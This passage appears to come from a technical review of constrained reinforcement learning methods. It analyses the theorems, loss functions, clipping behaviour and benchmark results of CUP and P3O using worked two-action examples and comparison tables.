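With γ = 0.99 and λ_GAE = 0.95, γ̃ is about 0.83, so the factor 1/(1−γ̃) in the cost constraint is about 6, while 1/(1−γ) is 100. When λ_GAE = 0, γ̃ equals γ and the new bounds reduce to CPO's.

The February version claimed that its bound was tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1−γ) at λ_GAE = 0. The retitled version has a different bound and claims only that it matches CPO's, so its contribution is covering GAE rather than providing a stronger guarantee.

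### Theorem 2

The main guarantee in the retitled paper, Theorem 2, limits how much reward an update can lose and how far it can exceed the cost limit:

J_R(π_{k+1}) ≥ J_R(π_k) − ι·α_k·√(2χ_k)·ξ_R/(1−γ̃),

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + ι·β_k·√(2χ_k)·ξ_C/(1−γ̃).

The subscripts on α and β allow them to change between updates. χ_k is the average KL divergence between π_k and the intermediate policy, so a bolder first step loosens both bounds. To get ξ_R, take the average absolute temporal-difference error in each state when the new policy acts and the old policy's V makes the predictions, then take the largest over all states. ξ_C is the same for cost. The remaining factor,

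ι = γ̃·(γλ_GAE(|S|−1) + 1)/((1−γ̃)(1−γλ_GAE)),

depends on the discounting and on |S|, the number of states.

At λ_GAE = 0, the cost bound is nearly the same as CPO's, with χ_k in place of δ and an extra factor β_k. This factor is a problem because a smaller β_k reduces the safety margin, yet in the theorem it also reduces the possible excess. At β_k = 0, the theorem implies that the new policy is feasible, even though the constraint is then the same as CPO's and has no margin. In the hazard example with a limit of 0.09, the policy with x = y = 0.5 satisfies that constraint. If step 1 arrives at this policy, step 2 keeps it, although its actual cost is 0.25.

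The theorem therefore cannot hold for every choice of β_k. Yang and colleagues also say that letting α_k and β_k go to zero gives steady improvement and safety in the limit. For that to happen, the policy changes would have to shrink along with the margin, so that the surrogate becomes accurate.

### How CUP carries out the projection

In practice, CUP replaces the constraint in step 2 with a multiplier ν. For a batch of T samples, it uses gradient descent to reduce

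(1/T) · Σ_t [ D_KL(π_{k+½}‖π_θ)[s_t] + ν·((1−γλ_GAE)/(1−γ))·r_t·A_C,t ].

The KL term holds the network near the result of step 1, and the second term lowers the probability of costly actions. The fraction equals 1/(1−γ̃). The algorithm adjusts the multiplier ν by the PPO-Lagrangian rule, with step size η_ν, then makes a limited number of passes over the data. The February version repeats the adjustment for each episode in the batch. The projection is approximate because ν may have the wrong value and gradient descent may stop before it reaches the minimum.

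This loss leaves out the margin. The February paper says this is for simplicity and gives two reasons. The first is that β should be very small when there are many states or actions. That followed from the February bound, but in the revised bound the required β grows with the number of states. The second is that reducing the distance to π_{k+½} already has a similar effect to the margin. In the two-action example the effects are opposite, because reducing the distance pulls p up towards 0.90, while the margin would pull it down towards 0.3.

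The retitled paper argues that the version with a multiplier is equivalent to the original projection. This requires the problem to be convex in policy space and some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. According to the proof, the current policy always does, because the cost expression is zero there. But by the paper's own definition, the expression equals J_C(π_k) there, so the current policy satisfies the constraint strictly only if its cost is already below the limit, which is close to what FOCOPS assumes. The constraint is also not always convex, because the square root of a KL divergence can be concave, as it is in the example between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Dropping the margin removes this second difficulty.

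Step 1 changes too. The retitled version replaces the α√D_KL penalty with PPO's clipped loss. This also gets rid of a square root that has no well-defined gradient at the old policy, where each update starts. (The formula in the paper's account of sampling prints 1+ε for negative advantages, where PPO has 1−ε.)

While ν is zero, the projection changes nothing and CUP is ordinary PPO. In the two-action example with p = 0.3 and a clipping range of ε = 0.2, the clipped loss keeps rewarding change until the cautious action's ratio falls to 0.8, which puts p at 0.44. An exact projection without the margin would use ν ≈ 0.17 to bring p back to 0.4. But ν stays at 0 because the old policy was under the limit, so the new policy exceeds the limit.

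The excess in the next batch is 0.04, so with η_ν = 1, ν rises to 0.04. Step 1 takes p to 0.552, and the projection lowers it only to 0.542. A full correction would need ν ≈ 0.63. Separating the two steps therefore does not remove the dual lag that Belouadah and colleagues criticize.

### Results on MuJoCo and Safety Gym

The 2022 experiments reused five tasks from the FOCOPS paper with the same cost limits. Each algorithm trained with ten random seeds for 500 iterations of 5,000 interactions. The table gives average reward, followed by average cost, for the four speed-limit tasks.

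| Task | Cost limit | CPO | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,012 / 112.5 | 481 / 131.1 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 | 1,010 / 83.3 | 1,025 / 40.4 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 35.6 / 54.9 | 27.4 / 49.6 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
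| Humanoid | 20.14 | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 | 322 / 22.9 | 308 / 18.2 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |

CUP was the only algorithm whose average cost stayed under the limit on all four tasks, and it earned the highest reward on three. On Swimmer, PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more, but their costs were two to three times the limit. On a fifth task, Humanoid-Circle, CUP earned 769 and FOCOPS earned 713, and both stayed within the cost limit of 50.

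The comparison looks less favourable to CUP next to the results that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. In those results, FOCOPS earned more than four times CUP's reward on Humanoid, and CPO earned about twelve times what it earned in the CUP paper. FOCOPS also earned slightly more than CUP on Ant, but slightly less on Hopper and Swimmer. Differences in training setup could explain some of this, but the baselines in the CUP paper clearly performed far below their best on Humanoid, so CUP's lead on that task is weak evidence.

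It is also unclear which algorithm produced the reported results. The two versions of the paper report the same results for CUP on all five tasks, but one describes step 1 with a KL penalty and the other with clipping.

On Safety Gym, Yang and colleagues used only three seeds and reported learning curves without a table of final scores. CPO and PCPO began with infeasible policies on two navigation tasks, which they took as a sign that convex approximations do harm. But the approximations cannot have made the initial policies infeasible, because those policies exist before any update, and could at most explain a slow recovery.

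In the first of three further tests, the multiplier stayed inactive while the estimated cost was under the limit and rose when the cost exceeded it, as the update rule requires. In the second, performance remained stable and the cost fluctuated around its target for α between 0.1 and 0.3. In the third, CUP adapted to cost limits from 10 to 30 on Swimmer. These tests support the claim that CUP needs little tuning within those ranges, but none varies β or compares the two-step update with a single combined loss.

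## Exact penalties: replacing the constraint with a hinge term

FOCOPS and CUP adjust the penalty weight on cost after each batch, so the weight depends on the old policy's behavior and tends to lag behind the current policy. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) instead uses a fixed weight and applies it only to the part of the predicted cost that exceeds the limit. Linrui Zhang and colleagues developed P3O, while Yiming Zhang led the separate team that developed FOCOPS.

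### The hinge penalty

CPO requires the cost surrogate to stay at or below the limit. P3O moves this requirement into the objective. With a single cost, and before any clipping, the update minimizes

−E[ r·A_R ] + κ·max( 0, E[ r·A_C ] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) ).

The first term is the reward surrogate, with its sign reversed because this is a minimization. The expression inside the maximum is CPO's cost constraint multiplied by 1−γ. It adds the predicted change in cost to the current excess over the limit. The penalty is κ times this sum when the sum is positive. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and the update optimizes only the reward surrogate. The penalty is called a hinge because its graph is flat up to the limit and then rises in a straight line.

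PPO-Lagrangian also penalizes cost, but its penalty applies both above and below the limit, so a large multiplier rewards the agent for reducing costs that are already within the limit. The hinge term is zero below the limit, so it does not reward these reductions.

In the two-action example, where the risky action has probability p and the cost limit is 0.4, the update minimizes

−p + κ·max( 0, p − 0.4 ).

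Below the limit, the objective has slope −1, so a higher p is better. Above the limit, the slope is κ − 1. With κ = 0.5, this slope is still negative, so the minimum is at p = 1. With κ = 2, it is positive, so the minimum is at the limit, p = 0.4. With κ = 1, the objective is flat above the limit, so every p from 0.4 to 1 minimizes it.

Starting from p = 0.3 with no multiplier yet in effect, FOCOPS had a target of 0.455 and CUP moved to 0.44. P3O with κ = 2 stops at 0.4 on its first update because the hinge depends on the predicted cost of the new policy.

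### The exactness theorem

A penalty is exact if minimizing the penalized objective solves the constrained problem at some finite penalty factor κ. According to Theorem 1 in the P3O paper, the hinge-penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem when κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum.

The proof is short. Write the constrained problem as minimizing f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for each cost i. Here f is the negative reward surrogate and g_i is the expression inside the hinge. Let x* be the optimum and ν_i ≥ 0 its multipliers. For any x,

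f(x) + κ·Σ max(0, g_i(x))

≥ f(x) + Σ ν_i·max(0, g_i(x))

≥ f(x) + Σ ν_i·g_i(x)

≥ f(x*) + Σ ν_i·g_i(x*)

= f(x*).

The first inequality holds because κ is at least as large as every ν_i, and the second because max(0, g_i) is never below g_i. The third holds if we assume that x* minimizes the Lagrangian, f + Σ ν_i·g_i, over all x. The final equality holds because each multiplier is zero unless its constraint binds. Since x* is feasible, its penalty is zero, so its penalized objective is f(x*). No other x has a lower penalized objective, so x* solves the penalized problem.

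The third inequality needs more support than Zhang and colleagues give it. They derive it from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which require the slope of the Lagrangian to be zero at x*. A zero slope implies a minimum in a convex problem but not in general, and this problem is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) states the missing assumptions: the objective must be concave (for a maximization), the constraint must be convex, and some point must satisfy the constraint strictly. The surrogate problem meets the first two assumptions if one searches over action probabilities, as FOCOPS does.

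The theorem also needs κ to be strictly greater than every multiplier. The argument so far shows that x* is a minimizer but does not rule out others. With the strict condition, the first inequality is strict at any infeasible x, so no infeasible policy can tie with x*. If κ only equals the largest multiplier, a tie is possible, as in the example at κ = 1, where p = 1 is as good as p = 0.4. Zhang and colleagues allow equality, and in their proof they claim a contradiction where they have shown only a possible tie. Milosevic and colleagues use the strict condition in their appendix but repeat the weaker one in their main text. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) also uses the strict condition in its description of the classical method for problems with any number of equality and inequality constraints.

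Exact penalties are much older than P3O. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, traces them to work by Eremin and Zangwill. Zhang and colleagues claim only to be the first, to their knowledge, to use exact penalties in constrained policy optimization.

### Why a smooth penalty misses the limit

The hinge has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to κ. A quadratic penalty avoids the kink. In the example it gives the objective

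−p + (κ/2)·max( 0, p − 0.4 )².

Above the limit, the slope is −1 + κ(p − 0.4), which is zero at p = 0.4 + 1/κ. The minimum is at this point if κ is at least 5/3, and at p = 1 if κ is smaller. The minimum is over the limit however large κ is.

| κ | Best p with the hinge | Best p with the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | any from 0.4 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
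| 100 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

Dolgopolik explains more generally that the smallest exact penalty factor is the rate at which the objective improves as one leaves the feasible set near the optimum, divided by the rate at which the penalty grows there. For the hinge in the example, both rates are 1, so the threshold is 1. A smooth penalty has zero slope at the constraint boundary, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. The ratio is then infinite, unless leaving the feasible set brings no improvement.

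Raising κ makes the quadratic penalty more accurate but harder to optimize. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), which constrains the probability of staying safe, notes that under gradient ascent, small quadratic penalty weights lead to serious violations, while large ones lead to rapid oscillation and frequent violations.

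A logarithmic barrier instead leaves the policy below the limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization, which Yongshuai Liu and two colleagues published in 2020, adds a term that goes to minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit from below. In the example, maximizing p + μ·log(0.4 − p) gives p = 0.4 − μ for any μ below 0.4. The agent therefore gets less reward than the limit allows, and it has to start from a policy below the limit because the logarithm is undefined at or above it.

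One can also keep the squared hinge and add a multiplier, as *PPO-EAL* does. With a multiplier of 0.9 and a quadratic factor of 10, the answer in the example is 0.41, compared with 0.5 for the quadratic penalty alone. The multiplier supplies most of the slope the penalty needs, and the quadratic term supplies the rest. The paper argues that the multiplier is necessary because penalty methods, including P3O, need very large or infinite factors to match the constrained problem. This is true of the quadratic penalty, but the hinge needs only a factor above the largest multiplier, though that multiplier is unknown in advance and may be large. PPO-EAL's exactness result requires multipliers close to the correct ones, so the method still has to learn them.

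### How large should κ be?

Theorem 1 sets a minimum for κ, but the minimum changes during training because each update is a separate problem with its own multiplier. In the earlier example starting from p = 0.3, now with the FOCOPS KL penalty at a temperature of 1.5, the multiplier for the first update is about 0.337, so a hinge with κ = 0.5 is steep enough to stop p at the limit of 0.4. The second update starts at that limit, where the KL penalty initially does not oppose a further increase in p, and the multiplier is 1. With κ still at 0.5, p rises to about 0.48. A value of κ that works early in training can therefore be too small as the policy approaches its best feasible reward.

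The minimum penalty factor also depends on the units of cost. If the risky action had a cost of 0.1 instead of 1, and the limit were 0.04 instead of 0.4, the best policy would be the same but the multiplier would be 10. A penalty factor of 2 would then be too small to affect the outcome, and p would go to 1.

One could simply choose an enormous κ, but Theorem 2 in the P3O paper suggests a reason not to. Theorem 1 concerns the states that the new policy will visit, which the algorithm replaces with the old policy's states, as CPO does. With m costs, this substitution changes the penalized objective by at most

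(1 + κm)·γ·ε·√(2δ)/(1−γ).

δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. ε is similar to ε_C in CPO's bound, but takes the largest value across the reward and all the costs. The error is thus of order κm√δ, so doubling κ roughly doubles the worst case unless the policy also moves less.

The bound is more useful for understanding scaling than for assessing any particular value of κ. With the settings from P3O's experiments (γ = 0.99, κ = 20, one cost and a KL threshold of 0.01), it is 294 times ε, which is far too loose to identify a good κ. Because it is only an upper bound, it also doesn't prove that a larger κ leads to a worse policy.

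A more direct problem with a large κ is that gradient descent overcorrects when it crosses the limit. Suppose each step changes p in the example by 0.01 times the slope. With κ = 2, p rises by 0.01 when it is under the limit and falls by 0.01 when it is over, so it stays close to 0.4. With κ = 20, p still rises by 0.01 per step when it is under the limit, but falls by 0.19 when it is over. It then takes 19 steps to climb back, so p averages only about 0.31. A first-order method may therefore spend most of its steps away from the minimizer, even though the exact penalty has the right one.

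In one of their two methods for setting κ, Zhang and colleagues multiply it by a constant greater than 1 after every gradient step, up to a maximum, and stop the update when the KL divergence leaves a chosen range. This avoids guessing the multiplier, but the user still has to choose the growth rate and the maximum. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) also strengthens its penalty in stages, so that the policy approaches the feasible region from outside. It changes a weight in the penalty close to the limit so that a finite factor is enough.

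The second way is to keep κ constant and normalize the advantages to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The listed experiment settings use κ = 20 for every task. Normalization removes the problem with units, so in the example the threshold is 1 whether the risky action costs 1 or 0.1. Zhang and colleagues report stable results across a wide range of κ. But Belouadah and colleagues, whose CSPO is a rival method, say that penalty methods in general need careful tuning and often large factors, and otherwise become too conservative or keep violating the limit.

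Normalization also makes the hinge switch on at the wrong point if it rescales the advantages but leaves the excess, (1−γ)(J_C − d), in its original units. From p = 0.3 in the example, the cost advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.46, and the first update would stop near 0.346. Later updates would approach 0.4 from below, so this does little harm. But if the risky action cost 10 and the limit were 4, the first update could go as far as 0.76 before the hinge switched on. The final target is still correct, because the predicted change is zero once the policy stops moving.

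The factor 1−γ matters just as much to the balance between the two terms. OmniSafe omits it and adds the full excess in cost per episode to the surrogate. With a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 30, the excess contributes 5 to the hinge, whereas the published formula would give 0.05 at γ = 0.99. If the advantages are normalized and the probability ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, an update can change the surrogate by at most 0.2, so the penalty would stay on throughout the update. If the measured cost were 20, the penalty would stay off whatever the new policy did. The method then resembles PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier that jumps between 0 and κ according to the old policy's cost, which brings back the delay that the hinge was meant to remove.

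### Several costs and infeasible starts

With several costs, P3O adds one hinge for each:

−E[ r·A_R ] + κ·Σ_i max( 0, E[ r·A_{C,i} ] + (1−γ)(J_{C,i}(π_k) − d_i) ).

Replacing the constraints with hinge terms avoids CPO's inner optimization. Every cost uses the same penalty coefficient κ, so κ must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier and may be far higher than the other costs require. Each additional cost also adds to the worst-case error in Theorem 2.

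P3O uses the same loss for feasible and infeasible policies, so it has no separate recovery step like CPO's. The penalty pushes an infeasible policy back until it is under the limit, but the reward term still pushes the other way, which slows recovery when κ is barely large enough. At p = 0.9 in the example, the slope towards the limit is 1 with κ = 2 but only 0.05 with κ = 1.05.

Zhang and colleagues' exactness theorem for P3O does not cover every starting policy, although they count the ability to start from any policy among the method's strengths. If no policy inside the trust region satisfies the limit, the constrained update has no solution for the penalized update to match. The penalized update still has a minimizer, which trades reward against the remaining excess over the limit at the rate κ.

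### P3O's experiments in 2022

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on two tasks with one cost each. They ran every method with five random seeds and 10 million interactions. AntCircle is a version of the CPO paper's circle task, with a radius of 10 and a cost of 1 for each step outside a much narrower safe zone. In PointGather, a point-shaped agent collects apples for reward and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. Each bomb also reduces the reward by 1, so even an unconstrained agent has some reason to avoid bombs.

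The table gives average reward, followed by average cost.

| Task | Cost limit | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 50 | 253.92 / 46.18 | 214.45 / 57.66 | 189.82 / 27.71 | 232.08 / 34.50 |
| PointGather | 0.5 | 4.57 / 0.51 | 3.11 / 0.73 | 3.49 / 0.48 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks. On AntCircle it also used more of its cost allowance than PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which finished well below the limit. Its lead over PPO-Lagrangian was 34% on AntCircle and 31% on PointGather. (The paper gives smaller percentages, because it divides the differences by P3O's own score.)

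The lead over FOCOPS on AntCircle was only 9%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. FOCOPS also ran with a temperature of 1.5, whereas the original FOCOPS experiments used 1.0 for robots running in a circle. Linrui Zhang et al. note that the temperature strongly affects FOCOPS's final performance, so the different setting may account for part of the gap.

On PointGather, P3O's average cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit. With a confidence interval of ±0.10, the excess may be noise, but the result does not support the paper's description of hard constraint satisfaction. PPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm with an average cost under the limit on both tasks. Ray and colleagues' feasibility-first ranking would place it above P3O on PointGather despite its lower reward.

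Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit on AntCircle, and P3O's cost converged to each new limit. On a Safety Gym navigation task, CPO achieved a high reward but never satisfied its constraint, much as Ray and colleagues had found.

A test of P3O with multiple constraints used a modified Safety Gym task with separate limits for entering hazards (25) and hitting pillars (20). When the loss included only one of the costs, the agent kept that cost under its limit but exceeded the other limit. When the loss included both, the agent satisfied both limits by the end of training but earned less reward than under either limit alone. The untrained agent often entered hazards near its starting point but seldom reached a pillar, and pillars became a problem only once it had learned to move faster. P3O thus recovered from an infeasible start on one cost while the other constraint was still inactive.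 The comparison included only unconstrained PPO and versions of P3O, so it does not show whether a Lagrangian method would have done worse.

In the last task, three agents had to spread out to three destinations without colliding, with a limit of 0.5 on the collision cost. Each agent observed only its own surroundings and used P3O's loss in place of multi-agent PPO's. Reward improved while collisions stayed within the limit. A version that trained its value networks on all three agents' observations earned more reward and satisfied the limit more strictly. The only outside baseline was again an unconstrained algorithm.

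## Clipping the cost as well as the reward

The hinge loss relies on the old policy's data, so P3O also has to keep each update small. Zhang and colleagues do this by applying PPO's clipping to the cost term as well as the reward term.

### The clipped cost term

For each sample, PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped reward terms. For cost, P3O takes the larger of the two:

L_C = E[ max( r·A_C, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_C ) ] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

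With a single cost, the full loss is PPO's clipped reward loss plus κ·max(0, L_C). Both clipped estimates are pessimistic, because the reward estimate is never above its unclipped value and the cost estimate is never below its unclipped value.

Clipping has no effect while a ratio is between 1−ε and 1+ε. Outside that range, the sign of the advantage determines whether the sample still has a gradient. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) lists the cases for reward, and replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the cases for cost. In the table, "advantage" means A_R for the reward gradient and A_C for the cost gradient.

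| Advantage | Ratio | Reward gradient | Cost gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1+ε | Off | On |
| Positive | Below 1−ε | On | Off |
| Negative | Above 1+ε | On | Off |
| Negative | Below 1−ε | Off | On |

The cost gradient also needs L_C to be positive, since otherwise the hinge is zero.

When an action brings both extra reward and extra cost, both advantages are positive. If the cost penalty pushes the action's ratio below 1−ε, the cost gradient vanishes and the reward gradient pushes the ratio back up. If the reward pushes the ratio above 1+ε, the reward gradient vanishes and the cost gradient pushes the ratio back down. When an action brings more reward and less cost, both gradients raise the ratio, and both vanish once it passes 1+ε.

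### A correction spread over several batches

Suppose the risky action starts at p = 0.6 in the two-action example, where the cost limit is 0.4. For both reward and cost, the risky action has an advantage of 0.4 and the cautious action has an advantage of −0.6. Without clipping, any κ above 1 would bring p down to 0.4 in a single update.

With ε = 0.2, the cautious action stops contributing to the cost gradient when p falls to 0.52, where its ratio, (1−p)/0.4, reaches 1.2. The risky action stops contributing at p = 0.48, where its ratio, p/0.6, reaches 0.8. Both actions still contribute to the reward gradient, which adds −1 to the slope of the loss and so always pushes p up.

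| Range of p | Slope of cost term | Slope of loss, κ = 1.5 | Slope of loss, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Below 0.48 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Gradient descent moves p in the direction that reduces the loss, so with κ = 1.5 the first batch ends at p = 0.52. If every update reaches its minimum, the second batch ends at 0.424 and the third at 0.4. With κ = 3, the first batch ends at 0.48 and the second at 0.4.

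At p = 0.48, the policy is still 0.08 over the limit. The clipped estimate of the excess is 0.104 because it excludes the cautious action's improvement after p falls below 0.52. Reducing p further would not lower this estimate, so a larger κ cannot push p below 0.48 in the first batch. In general, one batch can lower the clipped cost term by at most ε·E[|A_C|], which is 0.096 here. If the excess is larger, the hinge cannot reach zero within the batch, and the exactness theorem does not describe where the update ends because it concerns the unclipped loss.

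PPO-Lagrangian is less affected because it combines the advantages before clipping. With ν = 1.5, the combined advantage is −0.2 for the risky action and 0.3 for the cautious one. Each action then has a single gradient, which becomes zero at the edge of the band, and no separate reward gradient opposes the correction. The update goes from 0.6 to 0.48, whereas P3O with the same weight stops at 0.52.

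The delay is much longer if the cautious action is rare. At p = 0.95, the cautious action has a probability of 0.05, so its ratio reaches 1.2 when p falls to 0.94. With κ = 1.5, each batch raises the cautious action's probability by a fifth, and the policy needs 14 batches to get back to the limit. To continue past 0.94 in the first batch, κ would have to exceed 20.

Clipping can also help keep cost down when the reward pushes the policy past the limit. From p = 0.3, the risky action's reward gradient drops to zero at 0.36, which leaves the reward term with a slope of only 0.3. The cost term has its full slope of 1 as soon as p passes 0.4, so even κ = 0.5 stops the update at the limit. But the same κ is too small for the next batch, which takes p to 0.48, as with the KL penalty in the previous section.

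### Does clipping keep the policy in a trust region?

As in PPO, clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further out of the band, so a ratio can still leave it for other reasons. All ratios equal 1 at the first gradient step, so clipping doesn't affect that step, however large it is. The samples share one set of network parameters, so an update that improves one sample can push another sample's ratio further out. In the example with κ = 3, the risky action's gradient takes p from 0.52 to 0.48, which raises the cautious action's ratio to 1.3.

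*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, instead treats clipping as if it enforced |r − 1| ≤ ε and concludes that the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2. This is a reasonable approximation if every action's ratio stays inside the band, but clipping does not guarantee that. In the example, the divergence is 0.013 at p = 0.52, where both ratios are within the band, but 0.029 at p = 0.48, where one is outside.

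Colletti and Holzinger show that the gradient of PPO's clipped loss equals that of a loss with a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero for samples that still have a gradient and −r·A_R for the others. On five simulated robot tasks, the two losses produced indistinguishable training curves, as expected from identical gradients. The nonzero coefficient is just large enough to cancel the sample's gradient, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would also pull the policy back. The result therefore gives little support to the view that clipping acts as a trust region.

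The policy can change a lot even when the ratio stays inside the band. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two tokens, the pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. If one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.81, which is inside the usual band, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. The other token has a ratio of 100 when its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. Recovery from p = 0.95 is slow for the same reason, because the rare cautious action reaches its clipping boundary after a tiny change in the policy.

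The loss also contains ratios only for actions that the old policy took. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the probabilities of the other actions can drift without restraint. This matters for robots with continuous movements because they rarely visit exactly the same state twice, so a batch usually contains only one action per state.

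Earlier experiments on PPO had raised doubts about clipping. Colletti and Holzinger recount that Engstrom and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters* that code details explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, and that PPO's performance did not depend on clipping. Ilyas and colleagues found that these details, rather than clipping, kept the policy within the trust region. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites another study in which PPO could not keep ratios within the clipping range.

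More recent evidence comes from language models. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clipped term with

r·A − (|A|/2ε)·(r − 1)²,

where A is the reward advantage. For a positive advantage, this is largest at r = 1+ε, and beyond that point its gradient pulls the ratio back. They compared it with GRPO, a method that uses PPO's clipped loss without a value network, on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As they reused each batch more often, a growing share of GRPO's ratios left the band. Training became unstable at around 8 passes per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Their own method remained stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, though its reward rose more slowly at first.

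These results come from researchers promoting an alternative to clipping, and their reasoning runs had no KL penalty by default, which may have made drift more likely. The runs also had no cost constraint, but P3O's cost term uses the same ratios and also has zero gradient beyond the band, so it is no better at bringing the ratios back inside. The evidence supports clipping as a way to discourage large changes with little computation, but gives no reason to expect a bound like CPO's.

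### Stopping when the KL divergence grows

A common remedy, which FOCOPS also uses, is to stop the update when the KL divergence gets too large. P3O checks the divergence after every gradient step, and in the published experiments it moves on to the next batch once the average divergence exceeds 0.01. CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, uses the same clipped cost term and also has a KL stopping rule.

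In the two-action example, the divergence from p = 0.6 reaches 0.01 at about p = 0.53. With small gradient steps, updates on the first batch therefore stop there for both κ = 1.5 and κ = 3, before either action reaches its clipping boundary. Updates on the second batch stop at about 0.46, and those on the third at 0.4. At these settings, the stopping rule limits the correction and clipping has no effect.

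*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats early stopping and clipping as complementary. Stopping early keeps most ratios near 1, so fewer samples reach the clipping boundary, where clipping distorts the gradient. The stopping rule is more direct than clipping because it measures the change in the policy's whole action distributions. It is still weaker than a constraint because P3O, like FOCOPS, does not undo the step that crosses the threshold. An estimate from a small batch may also miss a large change in states outside the batch.

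The rule treats a step that raises cost the same as one that lowers it. Updates to a policy far above the limit therefore stop at the same distance as updates to a feasible one, and the agent continues to incur excess cost while it collects new data. A looser threshold would allow faster recovery, but the surrogates would be less reliable over the longer distance.

### Normalizing the cost advantages

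When P3O normalizes the advantages so that it can keep κ fixed across tasks, it replaces A_C with

z = (A_C − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the cost advantages in the batch. If the reward advantages have standard deviation σ_R, κ now has to exceed ν·σ/σ_R, where ν is the multiplier in the original units.

As the previous section showed, the excess over the limit needs the same conversion. Since the ratio averages 1 over the old policy's actions,

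E[ r·z ] = ( E[ r·A_C ] − μ )/σ.

To make the hinge switch on at the limit, one therefore has to divide the excess by σ as well and add back the mean. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, who trained a walking robot with P3O, give the corrected formula. For each cost, the expression inside the hinge is

L_C,norm + ( (1−γ)(J_C − d) + μ )/σ,

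where L_C,norm is the clipped cost surrogate computed from the normalized advantages, without the excess term. Without clipping, this is exactly the original expression divided by σ. The normalized variant is older than their paper: *CaT* (2024), on four-legged robots, had already compared its method with a baseline called N-P3O.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the policy is 10 over its cost limit, σ = 0.2 and μ = 0. The excess term should be 0.01 × 10/0.2 = 0.5. If the advantages are normalized but the excess is not rescaled, the term is only 0.1. The hinge then switches off when E[r·z] has fallen by 0.1, which is a drop of 0.02 in the original surrogate and 2 in the cost return. The update therefore stops penalizing cost when the policy is still an estimated 8 over the limit. Later batches continue the correction, but each removes only about a fifth of the remaining excess. The original P3O paper describes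 normalization without giving this rescaling, so anyone who follows its equations literally could make this mistake.

With the correct term of 0.5, the hinge stays active for the entire batch, because clipping with ε = 0.2 prevents the surrogate from falling by more than 0.2. How far the policy moves then depends on κ, the clipping boundaries and the KL threshold.

Wang and colleagues also give each constraint its own penalty factor, whereas the original P3O uses a single κ. They set the limits to zero for coming too close to an obstacle, exceeding joint limits and self-collision, so any violation in a batch puts the policy over the limit. As violations become rarer, σ usually shrinks, and dividing by it makes each remaining violation count for more. This suits a limit of zero, but a few noisy samples can then have a large effect on the update.

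OmniSafe's version of P3O applies PPO's clipping to the reward term but, unlike the published loss, leaves the cost ratio unclipped. Its cost gradient does not vanish at the edge of the band, so in the two-action example with unnormalized advantages, the first update would go from 0.6 to 0.4, even with κ = 1.5. The correction is faster, but the cost term no longer limits how far the ratios can move in one batch.

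The same code adds the raw excess, without dividing by σ or multiplying by 1−γ, so the excess term in the numerical example is 10 instead of 0.5. As the previous section showed, adding the raw excess can keep the penalty on for a whole batch.

These differences also affect comparisons between algorithms. Belouadah and colleagues ran their baselines in OmniSafe, with κ = 20 and a KL threshold of 0.02 for P3O. Their P3O results probably come from a loss with an unclipped cost term and a raw excess, so they may not reflect how the published method performs.

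## Penalties that adapt near the limit: C3PO and CSPO

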